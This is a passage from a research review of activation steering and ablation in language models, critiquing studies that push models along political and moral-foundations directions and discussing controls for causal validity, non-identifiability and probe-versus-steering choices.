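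Steering could work by retrieving stock phrases about familiar controversies. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 neutral facts about two events that it had no accurate information on: the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law, and the 2023 strike by American car workers. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470, both only just above the 0.43 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 21 essays per event. The content of the essays on the law is more persuasive evidence. Both versions supported the law, the liberal one for its benefits to the climate and marginalised communities and the conservative one for reducing dependence on Russia and China.

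In Llama-2, pushing heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while pushing heads from layer 22 onwards gave −0.022. Yet one of the ten most accurate heads for predicting lawmakers' scores is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.840. A position can thus be easy to read in layers where pushing it does almost nothing. A change made in a late layer has fewer layers left to pass through. Unequal numbers of pushed heads may also explain part of the difference, because most of the most accurate heads are in the earlier layers and Kim and colleagues don't state whether they pushed equally many in each region.

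### Judging bias, voting and rewriting

In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang applied the same kind of probe to tasks other than essay writing. The first task was to judge whether a statement leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the names of 40 lawmakers on six topics, and three steered models labelled them. Zhang averaged the labels at each of seven steering strengths (α) and correlated the averages with α. A negative correlation means that conservative steering led to more "liberal" labels.

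| Model | 8 heads pushed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

With 32 attention heads steered, Llama-2 labeled most statements conservative at α = −30 but overwhelmingly labeled the same statements liberal at α = 30. Zhang compares this to human confirmation bias, because if the model's position moves left, everything else appears further right.

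Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own position and the position it perceives along the same dimension. That doesn't explain why the effect reverses when 32 heads are steered. A simpler possibility is that steering left makes the word "liberal" a more likely answer. Without a way to predict the direction of the effect in advance, the task shows that steering affects political labelling but gives little evidence of how.

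The correlations also make the result look more precise than it is. Each uses only seven points, so it must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and five of the fifteen don't. A correlation near 1 shows that the average label changed steadily with α, but the change could be tiny. Zhang doesn't report how many labels were correct, which would show whether steering biased the models' labels or only made them less accurate.

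In the second task, the models answered as a liberal or a conservative and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang used 40 wordings and limited α to between −20 and 20. The liberal persona chose Biden almost every time in all three models, at every steering strength. This result is informative only about steering right, because steering left had almost no room to increase Biden's share. The conservative persona was less stable. Steering Llama-2 towards the conservative end produced more votes for Biden, while Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction. The 2025 paper describes Qwen as flat, but Zhang's 2026 thesis describes a modest rightward shift in both Qwen and Llama-3.1 that was weak and inconsistent across numbers of heads. Neither gives figures for the shifts.

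Zhang offers several explanations for this resistance. Choosing a candidate may depend on other representations, such as what the model has stored about each man. Post-training may favour answers that human raters find acceptable. The words "as a liberal" may also shift the relevant activations so far that steering has little further effect. Repeating the task without a persona would test this last explanation.

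For the third task, Llama-2 rewrote the 240 statements in neutral language while Zhang steered 32 attention heads. GPT-5 judged that the rewrites shifted left at −30 and right at 30, but people didn't check its labels. Under liberal steering, the rewrite of one statement about transgender rights referred to "systemic oppression", despite the instruction to be neutral. Under conservative steering, the rewrite of the same statement gradually became incoherent. The rewriting task is closer to Kim and colleagues' result than the voting task is, because it also measures the slant of free text.

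Zhang's thesis also applied the method to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images with the same kind of network it uses for text. Steering the prompt "A politician" left produced softer facial expressions, and steering it right produced more rigid postures. At a strength of 100 in each direction, images of Hillary Clinton showed her in a high-collared Zhongshan suit on the left and a black leather jacket on the right. These pictures are selected examples, but they suggest that the direction represents visual stereotypes as well as political positions.

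### English directions in other languages

A direction built from English text might encode English political vocabulary, in which case it shouldn't work in Turkish. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to find the 256 attention heads, a quarter of the model's total, that best separated the two groups. For each head, the steering direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The steered model answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass under 11 wordings of the instructions.

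In English, steering moved the model towards the chosen side with every wording. The same English directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues present the shifts as plots, without a table of coordinates. They do count the answers that were irrelevant or refusals, averaged over the 11 wordings:

| Language | Unsteered | Conservative, α = 20 / 25 / 30 | Liberal, α = 20 / 25 / 30 |
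|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 1.4 / 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 1.1 / 11.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 32.8 / 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 19.5 / 25.6 / 37.1 | 2.2 / 4.5 / 34.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 19.6 / 17.5 / 10.5 | 5.2 / 14.5 / 10.3 |

At worst, the model failed to answer 37 of the 62 propositions, or 60%. Such failures make the shifts plotted for languages other than English hard to interpret, and the researchers don't explain how they scored invalid answers. If an invalid answer adds nothing to the total, the score of a model that stops answering moves towards a fixed point near the centre of the compass, so a left-leaning model would appear to move right. The Turkish results under conservative steering are better evidence that an English direction works in another language, because nearly every answer was valid.

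In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) used steering to try to make answers more neutral in English, Urdu and Punjabi. To measure bias, they counted words from a short progressive list (such as "equality") and a short conservative list (such as "heritage"), then divided the difference between the two counts by their sum. By this measure, steering along a direction averaged over several layers halved social bias at a strength of α = 1, and stronger steering did worse.

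A response with no listed words, such as gibberish, scores zero on this measure, the same as a perfectly balanced response. Nadeem and colleagues therefore also scored fluency, penalizing very short, repetitive or ungrammatical responses. Quality fell on economic prompts in Punjabi. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of quality by aligning the directions for different languages in a shared space and adjusting the steering strength according to the model's uncertainty.

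Changing a model's questionnaire score doesn't guarantee a change in its concrete policy choices. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire and found that they agreed most with parties on the left. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre. These models were unsteered, but the gap suggests that steering may change a model's Political Compass result without changing its votes on specific laws. Zhang's simulated elections showed a similar gap between what models wrote and what they chose.

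### Invented quotations and a lean that remained

Tam's experiment used sentence openings about issues on which the two American parties disagree, such as "Medicare for All would". Across 150 prompts, Tam identified three kinds of change: reversed stances, changes of register and invented sources. The evidence consists of selected completions, with no ratings or counts.

Stances reversed most clearly on health care and wages. Output steered leftward described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective", while output steered rightward called it "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the leftward version cited the Economic Policy Institute on benefits to workers, and the rightward version cited the libertarian Cato Institute on costs to families. Output about Bernie Sanders hardly took a position, but its tone changed, from "champion of the working class" under leftward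 steering to "the radical left" under rightward steering.

Three of the ten steered completions that Tam prints for the five main prompts don't match the intended side. When steered right, the model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" by citing three medical charities that opposed repeal. When steered left, it had Barack Obama calling an expansion of the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, although support for expansion came mainly from Democrats. Steered right on the same topic, it called expansion "a power grab by Trump" and then defended its legality. In the Obama example, steering produced a speaker from the intended party but gave him the wrong position, which is a plausible failure for a direction fitted to the party labels of tweets.

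The most worrying result is that the steered model invented quotations from real people. Even the weakest steering produced a claim about a "massive tax increase" attributed to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman. Across the wider set, leftward steering produced invented quotations from Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky, among others. Tam could find no source for the statements, but a reader who knew the speakers' politics might find them believable.

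It isn't clear, however, that steering causes the inventions. When Tam removed the partisan direction instead of amplifying it, the completion about the Supreme Court still included a fabricated byline for the columnist Jonathan Turley, with a date and time. Llama may continue such openings as if they were news articles, which quote people. Tam's printed comparison has no unsteered completions, so we can't tell whether steering made fabrication more common or only changed who was quoted.

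Ablation didn't reliably produce neutral text either. Without the partisan component, the model gave a plain biography of Sanders, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Its output therefore leaned right on one prompt and left on another. Tam suggests that a general liberal lean may be spread through the model's weights, that representing partisanship may take more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed at layer 18. The first explanation doesn't fit the Medicare for All response.

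### Which controls the experiments used

The most useful control that none of the studies below reports is pushing the same attention heads equally hard in random directions. Any large push disturbs a model and might make it write shorter answers, become less cautious or stop following instructions, all of which can change a political score. Random pushes would show how much of the effect comes from this disturbance alone.

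| Study | Unrelated topics | Who judged the output | Check for damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | GPT-4o, compared with ten people on 21 essays | GPT-4o rated coherence |
| Zhang | None | Text matching for labels, GPT-5 for rewrites | Noted, without a count |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | None | Fixed scoring of multiple-choice answers | Counted invalid answers |
| Nadeem and colleagues | None | Word lists and a stance classifier | Automatic fluency score |
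| Tam | Five prompts | Tam's own reading | None |

Steering along a random direction would be an easy control to interpret. In a head's 128-dimensional output, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the political one. A random push of α = 30 would therefore move the output along the political direction only as far as a political push of α = 2 or 3, so any larger effect on slant would have to come from something else.

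Kim and colleagues' design rules out some kinds of damage as the explanation for their ratings. Damage alone might be expected to have similar effects whichever direction the model was pushed, but pushes in opposite directions had opposite effects. Pushes in late layers left the ratings unchanged, which also suggests that GPT-4o wasn't reacting to every alteration. However, damage can depend on the direction of the push, and can therefore look like a political trend. In Gurgurov and colleagues' Turkish results at α = 25, liberal steering spoiled 33 answers, while conservative steering spoiled almost none.

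Prompts on unrelated topics can test whether steering changes politics specifically. Tam tried five prompts without explicit political content. Asked where to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. It also gave different answers about the American Dream and the problems of young people, although the rightward answer about young people stressed affordable housing and a living wage, which are not typically conservative themes. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear partisan difference. This is some evidence that steering affects politics selectively, but five prompts at the lowest steering strength are too few to establish it. A stronger test would use hundreds of unrelated questions and raters who didn't know which way the model had been steered.

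## What steering and ablation prove about a direction

If steering a model along a direction v makes it write more conservatively, that alone doesn't show that v is how the model represents conservatism. Steering may push activations along v to values that never occur on ordinary text. The model may respond to v but normally get its political position from somewhere else. Steering along other vectors may have the same effect, and steering along v may change much more than politics.

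### Sufficient, necessary and specific

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if setting it to a suitable value produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. For example, if two attention heads carry the same information, changing either may be enough to make a statement conservative, so neither is necessary. A direction is specific to a concept if changing it affects that concept and little else. A direction for angry language might make statements on immigration more conservative, but it would also change restaurant reviews.

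Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested sufficiency and necessity using only values that a direction takes on natural text. They paired questions about films, cities, songs or athletes familiar to the model with questions about unfamiliar names, which models decline to answer more often.

Installation takes the direction's value from the unfamiliar question and copies it into the familiar one. Removal copies the value the other way. If F and U are the rates at which the model declines familiar and unfamiliar questions, then

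installation = (F with U's value − F) / (U − F)

removal = (U − U with F's value) / (U − F).

A score of 1 means the direction accounts for the whole natural difference. In a further test, called downstream rescue, the researchers disturbed an earlier layer, restored the direction to its natural value in a later layer, and measured how much of the lost behaviour returned.

| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
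|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| One "unknown name" SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

The grammar features, which help a very small model choose between "is" and "are", do well on every test. The Llama direction is nearly sufficient, but removing it has little effect. Someone who had tested it only by steering would have considered it a success.

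Restricting steering to natural values can greatly change the result. Earlier researchers had steered successfully with the "unknown name" feature, and when Che and Li repeated this, the share of unfamiliar questions that Gemma declined rose from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The method can detect an effect at natural values, since a direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points at such a value. Gurgurov and colleagues pushed along political directions by 25 standard deviations, so their results may also not hold at natural values.

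If removing a direction has only a weak effect, that is not conclusive either, because later layers can make up for the missing component and the information may also be present at other tokens. Zeroing the refusal direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Tam's earlier ablation of the partisan direction was at a single layer, and some completions still leaned left or right.

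### Vectors that steering can't tell apart

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the later layers use only the first, which equals the model's tendency to write conservative text. Adding the vector v = (1, 0) to the activation raises the tendency by 1. Adding u = (0, 1) has no effect, so adding v + u = (1, 1) also raises the tendency by 1. So does adding v + 10u = (1, 10), although its cosine with v is only 0.10.

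The general argument is just as short. For small pushes, a matrix J converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. If Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect, and no steering experiment can identify the "right" one. This problem is called non-identifiability.

The difference between v and (1, 10) matters when someone uses the vector for anything other than steering. As a probe, (1, 10) mostly measures the second number, which has nothing to do with the model's political output. Ablation can distinguish the two vectors. If the activation is (1, 0), removing its component along v leaves (0, 0) and eliminates the conservative tendency. Removing its component along (1, 10) instead leaves about (0.99, −0.10) and barely changes the tendency. Steering and ablation together therefore provide more evidence than either does alone.

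In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved the general result under this linear approximation and looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built mean-difference directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then added random perpendicular vectors to them. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting text. They measured the change in Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19.

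This supports the claim that successful steering can't show that a vector is exactly right. But v + u still contains all of v, so the trait scores would also stay the same if only v mattered.

The experiments give less support to the idea that models ignore most directions. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the model's next-token scores 54 to 105% as far as v did, so the two vectors were equivalent for the trait but not for the model's output as a whole. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the movement from adding the perpendicular vector was 27 to 53% smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector. Geometry alone would produce a 29% reduction, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as v and v + u. Qwen's reductions of 27 to 33% are close to that figure, so they are not evidence that it ignores directions.

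They also estimated that Llama's activations vary along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 prompts can reveal variation along at most 199 dimensions, and pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still affect the output.

Another comparison used two methods of finding a direction, the mean difference and the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the sentiment scores differed by an effect size (d) of only 0.19. That could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither changed sentiment much. When the researchers varied the type of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above their threshold. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise normally lowers d, because d divides by the spread of the scores. The algebra is sound,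 but it is still unclear how much the choice of vector can vary in real models.

### The best probe is not the best push

A direction can also fail to steer well because the researcher used the wrong steering method, as with the truthfulness probes that Sadeghi and Becker tested. To compare directions fairly, they steered along each one and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved on 200 neutral sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that caused the same average movement, so no direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more. The same comparison would suit political directions.

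The researchers added a constant λ to the covariance matrix, and increasing it moved the direction from a covariance-corrected probe toward the plain mean difference. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, probing worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance, while steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger. The best steering direction stayed closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

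For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first seemed to steer 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. When the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. In all six cases, a simple rule predicted where steering would peak by assuming that only the part of the steering vector along the mean difference changes the behaviour.

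Kim and colleagues, Zhang, and Tam in the earlier steering experiment all steered along probe weights. Their weak or erratic results might therefore partly reflect that choice of direction, and failing to steer a model with a probe is poor evidence that the model doesn't use political position. For Tam's tweets, the probe had an AUC of 0.935 under cross-validation and the mean difference had 0.715, so they are probably quite different directions. It would be easy to compare steering with each, at strengths that cause equal side effects.

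### Does separation predict steering?

Three studies had conflicting results on whether the distance between the two groups of activations helps predict if a direction will steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that better-separated groups give more reliable steering, and Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong correlation.

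| | Bas and Novak | Braun | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Six, from 3B to 14B |
| Material | 50 behaviours | 36 datasets | 38 datasets |
| Output | Free text, scored by GPT-4.1 | Choice between two answers | Multiple choice |
| Measure of separation | Gap between averages | Separation along the steering direction | Squared gap divided by variance within the groups |
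| Finding | r = −0.045 | Positive relationship | r = 0.76 |

Chance can't explain the disagreement. With 50 behaviours, a correlation of −0.045 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.24, far below 0.76.

The measures of separation are a more likely cause. Two groups with a gap of 2 and a spread of 4 are less well separated than two groups with a gap of 1 and a spread of 0.5, but an unscaled gap ranks the first pair higher. Bas and Novak also describe what they measured inconsistently, once as a gap between activations and once as a gap between trait scores.

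The two studies also measured different outcomes. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steeply the model's preference for one answer rose with steering strength. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered text, which is high for any trait the model already shows without steering. In their experiments, trait expression peaked at moderate strengths and then fell as the text deteriorated, a problem that comparing two fixed answers can't reveal.

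To find out why separation might matter, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew a concept's true direction. Their separation measure correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction, so noisy examples yield a vector that points partly the wrong way. They caution that their results on real models are only correlations, and they didn't test free text, which most political steering experiments produce.

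Bas and Novak found that steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 versus 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 versus 89.1). They suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge. This may matter for politics, and it would fit Tam's steered completion that gave Barack Obama a position on the Supreme Court that he was unlikely to hold.

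### Partisan directions before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base model, the text predictor Meta built it from. Tam gave both models 84 prompts about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters, such as how to cook a steak. Each prompt's partisan score is the projection of its layer 18 activation onto the direction from the congressional tweets.

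| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different SAE features active | 706 | 244 |

The base model continued the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the Instruct model described the organisation and listed its positions. Tam argues that post-training left the partisan structure intact but stopped it from affecting the output.

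The narrower range alone doesn't show this. Tam fitted the direction only to the Instruct model, and post-training may have changed what that direction represents. Tam acknowledges that interpreting the base model's scores as partisan would require a separate probe. A direction that captures little politics in the base model could still produce a wide range of scores by responding to something else.

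A single prompt also accounts for much of the range. The Heritage Foundation's score is almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. Without it, the standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20, still nearly three times that of the Instruct model, so one outlier doesn't explain the narrowing. The format of the prompts could be a more serious problem. The Instruct model's replies read like answers in a chat, and Tam doesn't specify whether that model's prompts included the usual chat markers. If they did, and the activations came from the last token, that token would be the same marker every time, which could narrow the scores on its own.

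The evidence from SAE features needs similar care. Tam examined five features with recognisable political content and found that all five were at zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model. They were rarely active in the base model either, where one responded to the Heritage Foundation prompt and another responded to six prompts, three of which were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam identified the features from their activity when the Instruct model reads partisan tweets, so they are inactive on these short prompts but not on all text.

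Tam then pushed both models along individual features on 12 prompts. The base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke" when pushed along a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric, and a moral imperative when pushed along a feature for progressive advocacy. The Instruct model gave a balanced description both times. The partisan score shifted equally in the two models, and Tam takes this as evidence that the representation still moves but no longer affects the text. But the shift had to be equal, because adding the same vector changes a projection by the same amount in any model.

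The conclusion that post-training cut the connection also conflicts with Tam's earlier experiment, in which pushing the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on health care and wages. The difference may come from how far each push moved the partisan score. A push along the anti-Biden feature moved it only 12% as far as an equally long push along the whole direction (1.46 against 12.00). The new experiment also included a push along the whole direction, but Tam reports only the change in score, not the resulting text. The results support the weaker claim that post-training made the model resist small partisan pushes.

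The direction is also not specific to political views. The Instruct model's answers were balanced, but its average score was 0.169, higher than the average for Republican tweets (0.080). About two thirds of that score is a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt. The SAE feature that adds most to the rest responds to numbered points, cited sources and formal language, a style more common in Republican tweets. A monitor based on this direction could therefore score a chatbot's answers as conservative because of their format.

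### What happens without political features

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) both steered models and removed features from them, testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9b-it on two-option political questions. When steered to the right, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly refused more often. Kabir suspected that Llama lacked the features needed to argue a conservative position. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many SAE features in Gemma as in Llama.

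To test this explanation, Kabir set 71 political features in Gemma to zero. Gemma had almost never refused before this change, but afterward it refused often on most topics. Kabir concludes that a refusal can come from a missing capability as well as from a safety rule.

The ablation shows that something in this set of features was necessary for Gemma to answer normally. It doesn't show that the features encode a political position, because Kabir measured refusals, not how the remaining answers leaned. Kabir also didn't compare the result with ablating 71 random features. He accepts that the ablation may have damaged other abilities, since the model sometimes failed to follow instructions. Most of the features had almost no effect on the output individually, while one had a very large effect, so a few features that aren't particularly political might be responsible.

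The comparison with Llama is weaker still. The number of active features depends partly on how each SAE was built, and Llama's SAE was trained on the base model. Tam found that Llama's base and Instruct versions shared only 28% of active features on a typical prompt, so an SAE for one may describe the other poorly. Tam's earlier steering also produced conservative text from the Instruct model. Llama doesn't seem to lack conservative content, though it may be worse at choosing a conservative answer than at continuing a sentence conservatively.

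### Controls for causal validity

No single experiment can establish causal validity. For a political direction, a convincing set of controls would include the following:

- Add the random pushes that the political steering experiments lacked, with equal side effects on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker did this when they steered three models towards admitting ignorance. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction.
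- Report how far each push goes beyond the values that the direction takes on ordinary political text. An effect that appears only outside this range shows control over the model, but not how the model normally works.
- Swap natural values between matched prompts, such as requests for a Democrat's and a Republican's statement on the same bill. Swapping in both directions tests sufficiency and necessity separately. None of the political experiments described so far did this.
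- Remove the direction at one layer and then at all of them, and check whether restoring it in a later layer brings the behaviour back. For SAE features, also remove the same number of random features that are equally active.
- Steer with both the probe and the mean difference, so that a poor choice of recipe doesn't look like evidence against the concept.
- Check tone, length, format and refusals as well as political slant, on unrelated prompts too.
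- Choose the layer, heads and strength on one set of issues, then test them on issues and wordings that played no part in the choice.
- State exactly how the edit changes the activation. Che and Li wrote the same values for their grammar features into a model in two ways, and the rescue score was 0.88 with one and 0.56 with the other.

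## Directions for moral foundations

Researchers have used the same methods to look for moral views inside language models, usually starting from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed this theory to explain why people's moral views differ. It holds that moral judgment draws on several innate concerns:

- care: concern about suffering and cruelty;
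- fairness: concern about cheating and injustice;
- loyalty: concern about betraying one's group;
- authority: concern about defying legitimate leaders and traditions;
- sanctity, or purity: concern about degradation and contamination;
- liberty, a later addition: concern about oppression.

In moral foundations theory, care, fairness and liberty are called individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding foundations because they hold groups together. In surveys, people who put more weight on the binding foundations tend to be more conservative. A model's direction for authority might therefore overlap with its direction for conservatism.

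Psychologists dispute the theory. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people condemn an act when they perceive harm in it, which would reduce the foundations to one. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues instead trace morality to seven kinds of cooperation. Even supporters have revised the list. Mohammad Atari, working with Haidt and Graham, split fairness into equality and proportionality, and found that the foundations don't cluster into individualizing and binding groups in every culture.

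### A vector for each foundation

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the base and Instruct versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from a published set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style and human experts reviewed them, which gave about 200 per foundation. Another 200 or so scenes break a social convention without being immoral. The vector for care is the mean difference between the care scenes and the convention-breaking ones, scaled to length 1.

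The subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as the sentence format and somebody behaving oddly, but it leaves what the examples for all five foundations have in common, such as describing something morally wrong.

Subtracting the same convention average from all five vectors also makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose the averages for care, authority and convention are vectors a, b and c of equal length, all at right angles. Then (a − c)·(b − c) = c·c, and the cosine between the two differences is 0.5, even though the cosine between a and b is 0. Yu and colleagues therefore compared foundations using direct contrasts such as care minus authority, in which c cancels out.

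### Agreement with human labels

Yu and colleagues checked the vectors against human judgment by projecting Reddit posts onto them. People had labelled each post with a foundation, and the posts had not been used to make the vectors. At the best layer of every base model, posts about a foundation scored higher on average than the comparison posts. But the separation was weak, with the median AUC across the base models ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

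Moving from invented scenes to Reddit posts is a hard test, so a low AUC is unsurprising. However, the researchers chose the layer with the largest separation in the expected direction, and they report no results for random vectors whose layers were chosen the same way. The paper also describes the comparison posts inconsistently, sometimes as all posts without the label and sometimes as only non-moral posts. If they are non-moral, the care vector could separate the two groups by detecting moral talk of any kind.

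Post-training changed the separation in different ways. It strengthened care in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, and weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

Some pairs of foundations are barely separable in the paper's direct contrasts, although the paper calls the foundations "highly separable linear axes". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, posts about loyalty and authority differ by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for posts about sanctity and authority. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.07 gives an AUC of 0.52. The gap between loyalty and authority was 0.27 or less in all 14 models.

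Yu and colleagues present their results as support for several moral foundations over a single sense of harm. Even clear separation between the foundations would be poor evidence for that, because a model can distinguish scenes about flags from scenes about food by their subject. Schein and Gray claim that people judge both kinds of scene by perceived harm, which is compatible with the subjects being different, and separating the texts doesn't test how people judge them.

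### Features that make up the vectors

In four of the models, Yu and colleagues looked for the SAE features whose directions were closest to each vector. They used GPT-5.1 to describe the features, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

Some care features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit their foundation well. One responds to graphic descriptions of suffering and another to atrocities such as the Holocaust. The authority features are less convincing. One responds to polite, expert-style answers, and its top texts include advice on household clutter. Another responds to job titles containing "assistant". Both concern people or texts that have authority more than the duty to obey. A fairness feature responds to how studies grade their evidence, which has more to do with the quality of evidence than with treating others justly.

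The paper also classifies one feature inconsistently, which suggests an error. The text places it under the care foundation, as an example of emotional distress, but the table places it under authority, as responding to management systems. The researchers found no feature for loyalty that they could label with high confidence.

### Steering questionnaire answers

Yu and colleagues then steered the models' answers to a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks for ratings from 1 to 5. They added a vector to the activation at the last token of the prompt. The vector was up to 20% of the activation's typical length. The score was the average of the five ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each.

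In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose in a nearly straight line as the push grew. The effects were small. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reported slope of 1.42 means the strongest push moved the average rating by about 0.28 points. For the base version of Mistral-7B, with a slope of 0.13, the same push moved the rating by less than 0.03 points. The effect also varied widely between foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope per unit of push for authority was less than a fifth of that for care.

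The 68 out of 70 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise that also fitted a straight line. Almost any direction has a roughly linear effect when the push is small, and a random direction would raise the score at about half the layers. With 28 or more layers to choose from, random directions might often pass too, but the researchers didn't test any.

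Steering with the sum of a foundation's ten closest SAE features had a larger effect than steering with the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this may be partly because the features disturb the model more. The strongest steering with features lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, while steering with the whole vector lowered it by at most 0.6. In the other three models, both methods lowered scores by similar amounts.

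Yu and colleagues scored only the foundation they were steering, so we can't tell from their results whether steering towards care also raised fairness or lowered authority. They used the care-minus-authority contrast to test the link with politics. Steering towards care should make a model describe itself as more liberal, which happened in four of the 14 models, while six became more conservative and four hardly moved. The same steering worked better on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, a different account of what people care about, where 76% of the shifts had the expected sign.

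### The angles between six probes

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how the foundation directions relate to each other. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2 with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. The dataset had 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one, such as "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each foundation at each layer to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, which gave 96 directions.

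Every probe was at least 87.5% accurate on its 16 test sentences, and most scored 94 to 100%. The cosines between the six directions at layer 7 are more informative:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
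| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average cosine between the directions is 0.26, whereas unrelated directions in this space would typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. If each direction were the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another, the shared part would make up about 26% of each direction's squared length.

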